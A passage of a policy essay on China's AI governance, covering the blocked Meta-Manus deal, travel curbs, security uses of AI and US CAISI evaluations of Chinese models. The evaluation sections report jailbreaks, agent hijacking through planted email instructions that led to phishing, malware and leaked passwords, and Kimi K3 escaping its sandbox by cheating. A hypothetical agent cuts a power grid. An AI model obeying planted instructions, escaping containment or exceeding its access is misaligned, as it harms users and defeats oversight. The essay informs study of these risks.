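The strongest measure concerned Butterfly Effect, the developer of Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as research for its users. The company began in China but had already moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore, after an American venture capital firm led a funding round. On 29 December 2025, the company announced that it was joining Meta in a deal worth about $2 billion.

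On 8 January 2026, China's commerce ministry announced an assessment of Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*. The competition regulator and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, also examined the deal. The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*, citing the Financial Times, adds that in March the authorities barred two Manus co-founders from leaving the country. On 27 April the NDRC office that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to cancel it. By then Meta had completed the deal and built Manus's technology into some of its products.

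The office gave no detailed reason. CGTN's *China blocks foreign acquisition of Manus, orders transaction cancellation* (2026) relays the notice in two sentences, which mention only compliance with laws and regulations. Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) therefore says the deal had "apparently" raised concerns about the transfer of advanced technology. This inference is well supported, because Beijing had reportedly already called the purchase a "conspiratorial" attempt to hollow out China's technology base. Bargaining may also have played a part. A person briefed on the decision told the Financial Times that it was meant to deter similar deals and build leverage before a meeting between Xi and Donald Trump.

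Formally, the deal took place outside China. According to a legal analysis published by Chambers, the buyer was a Delaware company and the public seller a Singaporean one. The office still prohibited the acquisition of "the Manus project". Founders elsewhere will have learned that moving a company to Singapore does not put it beyond Beijing's reach, at least while Beijing can keep the company's founders in China.

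Kenneth Zhou, a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, writes in *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026) that the Manus order was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition in Chinese AI under the 2021 investment review rules. In NTU's *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus* (2026), Dylan Loh, an associate professor in Singapore, uses vocabulary close to Zeng's when he says the authorities are prepared to "securitise the AI space". His meaning is narrower because he is describing a block on selling AI, whereas Zeng wrote about language that encourages people to develop it.

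The order worked. Exame's *Sob pressão de Pequim, IA Manus se separa da Meta* (2026), drawing on agency reports, says that Meta cut off Manus employees' access to its internal data in June and that the founders and investors bought the company back. Manus announced in September that it was independent again. On 8 October Butterfly Effect said it had raised more than $500 million in a round led by the investment firms Boyu Capital and IDG Capital. The Chinese internet company Tencent also took part. According to Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars*, the two co-founders had appeared at a product launch in Singapore the month before, so they could evidently travel again.

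Beijing prevented an American company from owning Manus, and Manus kept investors' support. The gain for self-reliance is less obvious. Manus is still based in Singapore, although it says it is also building teams to develop products for the Chinese market. The order did not replace any foreign chips or software. It protected Chinese know-how, which is the part of the self-reliance policy that security law can most easily serve, because officials can forbid a sale but cannot produce better chips by decree.

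### Travel limits on AI staff

China has tightened travel controls on AI talent in stages. In March 2025 the authorities reportedly advised AI executives against visiting the United States. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval for any trip abroad. Officials choose people for their importance to the country, not simply for their rank or employer, according to the Bloomberg report, which The Straits Times republished as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that in September the authorities extended the approval requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips.

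Both reports rely on anonymous sources, and the industry ministry did not respond to Bloomberg. Nobody outside the government knows how many engineers the limits cover. The reports are plausible because China has long imposed similar limits on nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state firms, though extending them to private AI companies is new.

AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports on a separate, public set of exit rules. From 15 September 2026, the authorities can stop people from leaving if they consider them a danger to China's "industrial or technological security". The rules cover far more than AI, but they give officials an explicit ground for keeping an engineer in the country.

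Sixteen months earlier, by contrast, the white paper had promised to promote the lawful movement of "capital, talent, technology" across borders, and said that China's security measures would "in no way impact normal commercial, scientific, academic or people-to-people exchanges". Officials could answer that a leading researcher's trip to California is not a normal exchange, but then the assurance would cover only exchanges to which they do not object.

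The limits may also backfire in the way Zeng feared. Bloomberg points out that engineers with global ambitions may leave earlier in their careers, before anyone considers them important, and that private firms may struggle to recruit and keep staff. Evidence of either effect would take years to appear.

### AI for the police and security services

The security bodies also want to use AI themselves, as the minister of state security made clear in April 2024. Three months later, the Third Plenum called for "technological empowerment for national security". A security service would be reluctant to use an American model for its work, so this demand for AI should mostly benefit Chinese developers.

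Zhu Qichao's article *AI Empowerment of National Security* gives the fullest description of what this might involve. AI could combine social media data, satellite images and open sources to identify threats. It could also suggest courses of action to decision-makers, watch borders for unusual activity, and detect attacks on critical infrastructure. Zhu wants the security system to predict threats instead of reacting to them.

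Nearly all of Zhu's named examples are foreign. He describes the American company Palantir's Gotham system, which combines data from separate intelligence agencies, and American army exercises in which AI cut the time from finding a target to hitting it from hours to less than a minute. His article is therefore better evidence of ambition, and of how closely Chinese strategists watch the United States, than of what Chinese agencies have built. He also warns that opaque models can hide bias, that several AI systems working together may behave unpredictably, and that dependence on algorithms could create new weaknesses in the infrastructure they protect.

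*Can China become the AI superpower?* (Horton and Zeng, 2021), an interview for the London think tank Chatham House, traces a national effort to build AI tools for governing back to 2017. Exhibitors at a public security trade fair in Beijing have shown facial recognition cameras. Police can use such tools to find a missing child, which serves public safety, or to find a protester, which serves Party rule. Buying them from a Chinese company therefore does not make self-reliance the purpose of the purchase.

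### Do these measures outweigh safety measures?

Whether the security framing serves self-reliance more than safety depends on what counts as safety. If ordinary harms count, the state applies safety rules far more widely than measures to protect technology. The chatbot standard alone lists 31 risks for companies to test, most of them ordinary harms, and hundreds of services have gone through the filing procedure. But the state has acted much more forcefully to protect technology than to prevent catastrophic risks. Officials have reversed a completed $2 billion sale and reportedly restricted the movements of an unknown number of engineers, while the guidance on dangerous capabilities remains advisory and the mandatory standard for agents is still a draft.

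Safety appears to be a leading concern in Chinese leaders' public statements, but it is barely visible in the state's forceful interventions. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), published by MIRI, an American research institute that campaigns against the development of superhuman AI, cites Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden on AI and nuclear weapons, a speech at Davos by Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, and Xi's address in Shanghai in July 2026.

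Comparing the interventions is also somewhat unfair, because the authorities had the means to block a sale but not to stop a dangerous model. The NDRC's review office could stop the Manus sale within four months because its rules had existed since 2021 and a change of ownership is easy to identify. To stop a dangerous model, a regulator would need a test, a threshold and the legal power to act on the result. China lacked all three in October 2026, and other governments have also found such tests hard to design. The leadership could have built these tools sooner if it had considered them urgent, so their absence is still some evidence of its priorities, though weaker evidence than a refusal to use existing powers would be.

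The count also overrepresents measures that become public. Meta could not have hidden the loss of Manus, but a Chinese developer that quietly fixed a model at the CAC's request would have no reason to announce it. There is also an error in the opposite direction, because China pursues self-reliance mostly through research funding, subsidies and state purchasing, which a list of security measures leaves out.

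The measures also have mixed motives. The questions to Nvidia could reflect ordinary cybersecurity concerns, and the travel limits could be ordinary counter-espionage, in line with the security ministry's warnings about leaks. The United States restricts chip exports and reviews foreign purchases of its technology companies without a holistic national security concept. China would probably have done much the same without one, so these measures are better evidence of what its leaders want to protect than of the doctrine's effect on policy.

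## Do these aims conflict or support one another?

Under the Party's doctrine, protecting the public from an AI disaster also protects the Party, because people might turn against a government that failed to prevent one. The two aims mostly agree before an accident but are more likely to conflict afterwards, when engineers need information that officials may prefer to withhold. Self-reliance creates a separate conflict with public safety, because China's developers compete by publishing powerful models whose safeguards anyone can remove.

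### How an accident becomes a political risk

*China's National Security in the New Era*, the government's May 2025 white paper, assumes that one kind of danger can turn into another. Section III.1 calls for planning every field of security from the standpoint of political stability. It then directs officials to block the "pathways" along which risks travel between fields, and to keep non-political risks from becoming political ones. The Chinese text adds a medical image, "avoiding cross-infection", which the official English omits. The stated goal is the Party's long-term rule and the country's lasting stability.

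Section II.3 of the white paper argues that without political security, China would fall into "fragmentation and disarray", and nobody could protect the people's long-term interests. Officials therefore have to notice political dangers early, including those that start in other areas. A chemical spill, for example, starts as a matter for safety inspectors and becomes political when residents blame the government for it.

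Section II.5 of the white paper puts first the risks to national rejuvenation that it calls *quanjuxing fengxian*, risks that affect the whole situation. A few lines later, it uses a different term, *xitongxing fengxian*, in a passage about risks that cross borders, spread between fields and accumulate. The English version uses "systemic risks" for both. An AI accident could qualify under the first term because of its size, or under the second because it spreads between networks.

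Under the holistic national security concept, an AI catastrophe matters partly because it would threaten the regime and partly because it would kill people, whose safety the doctrine names as its purpose. The political motive may be at least as strong as the humanitarian one, since leaders who fear losing power after a disaster have a strong reason to prevent it.

But the political motive gives officials most reason to prevent harm that is sudden, visible and inside China, and that the public could blame on official neglect. It gives them much less reason to worry about a criminal using a Chinese model to attack a hospital in another country, or about damage so gradual that nobody connects it with a decision in Beijing. An engineered pandemic that began abroad would be an exception, because it would probably reach China.

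### An attack on a power grid

Suppose an AI agent breaks into the control systems of a provincial power company in winter and cuts electricity to several cities for two days. The agent could be working for an attacker or pursuing a harmless task by means its operator never approved.

The event begins in two of the doctrine's twenty fields, networks and AI. Within hours it affects people's security, as heating fails and hospitals run short of generator fuel, and economic security, as factories and payment systems stop. Rumours spread about the cause, and residents start asking why the company gave an agent so much access, or why no regulator had tested it. Once residents become angry at the government, the outage is also a political risk.

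Under the doctrine, officials should break this chain as early as they can. Testing the agent and limiting its permissions would break it at the start, which would both save lives and protect the Party. Deleting posts about the outage would break it near the end. The rule in section III.1 covers both responses without ranking them.

The aims conflict in the following days, because a power company in the next province may be running the same agent, and its engineers need to know which model was involved, what access it had and how it got in. A confidential notice could reach the large utilities but miss a small hospital or a foreign company that uses the same software. If the agent then causes a second outage, the Party is worse off than if it had published the technical details after the first. Central leaders who think ahead would therefore have a political reason to disclose. But the first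 to know what happened is probably a local official who approved the agent, and he has a personal reason to stay quiet.

A two-day power cut in one province would be unlikely to interrupt national rejuvenation, but simultaneous failures across the country might. The aim of self-reliance would also affect the official response. The authorities could use an American AI agent's failure to argue for buying Chinese products, whereas an honest report on a Chinese agent's failure would hurt a company the state wants to succeed.

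### What American evaluators found

The US government has tested Chinese models both for repeating Party narratives and for helping with harmful requests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), conducted the tests. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the first round, in which CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. CAISI published the results on 30 September 2025.

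| Models and date of results | Political alignment | Resistance to misuse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | Echoed four times as many misleading Party narratives as the American models | R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, against 8% for the American models |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Matched about 26% of Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English | None reported |
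| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | None reported | None reported |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | None reported | Refused most overtly malicious cyber requests, but never refused to develop working attacks |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | None reported | Safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks |

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model ignore its safeguards. In the first round, CAISI also tested "agent hijacking", in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow the planted instructions than those built on leading American models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over passwords in a simulated environment.

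The political result is less dramatic than "four times as many" suggests. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, V3.1 matched misleading Party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones on one set of questions. iHLS, an Israeli security news site, reports that the test had 190 questions on Chinese history and politics and that DeepSeek's answers "consistently" reflected the Party's narratives. "Consistently" is too strong a word for rates of 5% and 12%. The later figure for Kimi K2 Thinking does not show whether alignment with those narratives rose, because CAISI had expanded the set of questions by then.

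The evaluators work for a government that wants American companies to win. The White House's AI Action Plan instructed CAISI, part of NIST, to evaluate Chinese models, including for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's views. When NIST published the first results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* highlighted the phrase "adversary AI".

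Even so, CAISI has published results favorable to Chinese developers. In 2025 it found DeepSeek's best model more expensive to use than a comparable American one, but by May 2026, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than its American counterpart on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks worked on that model. CAISI would have had little reason to publish these two favorable findings if it only wanted to disparage Chinese AI.

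CAISI's method also put GLM-5.2, the Chinese model, at a disadvantage. The evaluators downloaded it and ran it on their own servers, so they did not test any filters that Z.ai, its Beijing developer, adds to its own service. They tested the American models with such filters switched on. The comparison is fair when the concern is a determined attacker, who can also download GLM-5.2, but it may understate how well Z.ai's service protects ordinary users.

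Chinese developers assess their models' ability differently, though they have published less about safety. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro roughly matches American models released two months earlier, whereas CAISI put it about eight months behind. Z.ai reported strong coding results for GLM-5.2 but no results of its own on cyber capability, agent hijacking or safeguards.

In August 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained that CAISI had stopped publishing results on censorship and propaganda. He quoted the instruction in the Action Plan and asked Lutnick whether the tests would continue (Khanna, 2026). He had a partisan interest in embarrassing the administration, but the three evaluations from 2026 support his complaint because they don't cover politics. As a result, CAISI has published nothing since 2025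 that would let readers compare political control and resistance to misuse in the same model.

### Can the same tools serve both aims?

China's regulators already have much of what they would need to regulate catastrophic AI risks, including a filing procedure, signed test reports and the power to suspend a service. They could add questions about pathogens or malware to the existing assessment by revising a standard, whereas a country without a filing system would first have to create one.

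The tests themselves transfer less well. Regulators can test a model's political answers with a list of questions, but to test for dangerous abilities they have to examine what it can do. CAISI sent 30 single requests with an openly malicious purpose to GLM-5.2, which refused most of them, even when the evaluators used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when they gave it ten tasks that involved turning known software flaws into working attacks, with up to 300 rounds of work on each. A Chinese assessor using a bank of questions the model should refuse might well pass it.

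The biology results support the same conclusion. GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive questions than other Chinese models, but far more than the American ones. CAISI measured only whether the model complied and how detailed its answers were, not whether they were correct, so a high score does not show that the model could help anyone make a weapon.

Suspending a service would stop an agent that runs on the developer's servers, but not copies of the model that people have already downloaded and may have stripped of safeguards. Political restrictions may last somewhat longer than safeguards after release. In tests for the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*, developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the Party's guidance of opinion, although other groups have made DeepSeek's R1 answer sensitive questions.

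### Competition for effort

A ten-person compliance team that spends more time updating political keywords has less time to study whether its company's model can break into a server. The binding rules require the keyword updates but not the hacking study, so a manager short of staff is likely to put the updates first. How much this reduces safety work is unclear, because Chinese companies do not usually publish how they divide their staff.

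The American evaluations give some indirect evidence against a simple trade-off. R1-0528 was the most censored Chinese model that CAISI had tested by December 2025, and also the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. If political training had displaced safety training, one would expect the most censored model to be the least secure. Three models from one company are a very small sample, though, and even R1-0528 responded to 94% of malicious requests under a jailbreak. DeepSeek had evidently put work into political answers that did little to protect its models from misuse.

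GLM-5.2 suggests that a Chinese developer can improve safeguards while facing the same political duties. It also resisted CAISI's automated search for new hijacking attacks for longer than the other open models, though not for as long as closed American ones. Z.ai may have made the model harder to hijack for commercial reasons, since businesses will not give an agent access to their email if a stranger can take over the agent. No similar customer pays for a model to refuse questions about pathogens, which may be why Z.ai made less progress on those refusals.

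Political tests and safety tests compete for money more than for skilled people. An inspector who can judge an answer about the Party's history is unlikely to know whether a description of a virus is dangerous, so cutting political tests would free money and managers' attention but would not supply the biologists that safety testing needs. Self-reliance probably competes with safety more directly, because the engineers who could test a model for dangerous abilities are also the ones companies need to build the next model.

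### Does secrecy hide accidents?

The rule against political spillover gives officials a reason to keep an AI accident quiet, and the way the state assigns blame may add another. In section III.2 of the white paper, the government says it has set up a "responsibility system" for social stability and improved how it traces responsibility after workplace accidents. The threat of punishment encourages managers to prevent accidents, but it also means that whoever was in charge risks more by reporting one.

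Chinese officials publish figures on accidents in other fields. The same section reports 389 serious workplace accidents and nine major ones in 2024, the first year major accidents fell to single digits. The Party can evidently discuss workplace deaths without treating the numbers as a political threat. However, those figures were all improving, and the state collected and published them itself. The white paper contains no comparable figures for AI accidents.

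Preventing a second accident depends mostly on reporting the first one to the government rather than to the public. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, argues in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on when to notify each other. In China, TC260's advice to report incidents is not binding.

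Evidence that officials have suppressed a serious AI accident would be hard to find, since successful suppression leaves no trace. The best-known failure of a Chinese model, Kimi K3's escape onto the open internet, became public through an outside researcher. Khanna quotes the researcher as saying the model lacked "the guardrails to prevent it from cheating or escaping the sandbox". The escape happened during third-party testing, so the outside disclosure does not show that Moonshot hid anything.

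The United States has also kept some AI assessments secret. In Just Security, a former official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department writes that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the results then remained unreleased inside the government. Khanna cites reports that CAISI was later blocked from publishing some assessments. The country's open political system did not prevent such delays, though it makes them easier to discover.

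### The dialogue with the United States

Rivalry between China and the United States does not rule out cooperation on AI. In May 2026, Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it aimed to keep the most capable models away from "non-state actors", which include criminals and terrorists, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Sun Chenghao, a senior fellow at Tsinghua University, expected a broader agenda than in 2024, including the effect of AI on youth employment. He suggested discussing chip exports in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere.

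Officials prepared the next step during trade talks in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xi then visited Washington, and on 25 September the two sides agreed to regularly discuss the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the White House expected a meeting by November.

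The US and Chinese governments did not quite agree on what to call artificial intelligence. Trump prefers "super intelligence" and wrote that Xi seemed to like the term. China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording" but did not adopt it, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The difference has mattered little in practice so far, because both governments' accounts include the same dialogue and channel.

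The gaps in the agreement matter more. InfoCom, a Greek technology outlet, pointed out that the White House had given no starting date for the channel, had not defined which incidents would justify using it, and had not explained what each side would share. Experts who spoke to VOA suggested some answers:

- Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Australia had by then accused an OpenAI agent of breaching a government health data portal, so the danger was not hypothetical.
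- Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.
- Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separated accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks. She said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders.

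The power-grid attack would meet Chan's test and probably Sisson's. It would also be awkward for China, because a useful notification would have to include the agent's method and the weakness it exploited. Beijing would be telling its main rival how to cut power to a Chinese province. Washington would face the same problem if the attack were on an American grid. Triolo therefore thought the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that its survival would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

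On 10 November 2026 Bessent explained in more detail what Washington wanted. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said that Trump and Xi would continue the dialogue in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. An exchange on pre-release testing could strengthen the Chinese experts who want compulsory tests, because Beijing would need something to contribute.

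China's pursuit of self-reliance is difficult to reconcile with keeping capable models from non-state actors, because Z.ai and Moonshot release some of the strongest models in the world for anyone to download. The joint British and American UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities shows that the problem is no longer remote. Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so a real power company should be a harder target.

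Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be near the limit of what the relationship allows. He argues that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes each side wary. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. McGuire still sees some value in the talks as a way for both governments to understand the risks and build confidence.

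### Which explanation fits?

Goto makes the most general argument that the aims undermine each other. He sees anxiety about Party rule behind much of China's conduct and argues that this conduct can damage the country's security. For example, he says that national security laws that apply abroad discourage foreign investment, which harms the development that the doctrine calls inseparable from security. He was not writing about AI, but his argument fits the travel limits on engineers. Triolo and Chan are implicitly more hopeful, since they expect governments with very different political aims to find some accidents that both want to prevent.

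Each explanation of China's AI oversight also implies something about how the aims should interact.

| If the main aim were | One would expect | Record to mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting Party rule | Strict political tests, and silence about embarrassing accidents | Strict political tests; outsiders cannot check the silence |
| Preventing catastrophe | Compulsory tests for dangerous abilities, and limits on releasing open models | Advisory guidance, a draft standard for agents, and no known limits on open release |
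| Self-reliance | Forceful protection of technology, and little sharing with the United States | Forceful protection, but also talks that may cover testing methods |
| Protecting Party rule, with catastrophe as one threat to it | More attention to AI after visible accidents, mainly where they could disrupt China | More official warnings after the Hugging Face attack, including about government, finance and energy |

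The last row matches the doctrine and much of the record. It explains why officials began addressing loss of control after agents had broken into real systems, and why their advice concentrates on agents operating inside organisations. Self-reliance better explains the tolerance of open models, which criminals in China can download as easily as criminals abroad.

The combined explanation is also the easiest to fit to any evidence, because almost any policy could count as preventing a political risk. It would be tested if Beijing restricted a Chinese model that mainly endangered people abroad, because fear for the regime would not predict that. A serious accident at home would test it too. Leaders who saw catastrophe as a threat to their rule should want every operator of the same system to learn the technical cause, even if they censored public criticism. If they also suppressed the technical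 cause, the Party would remain exposed to a repeat of the accident.
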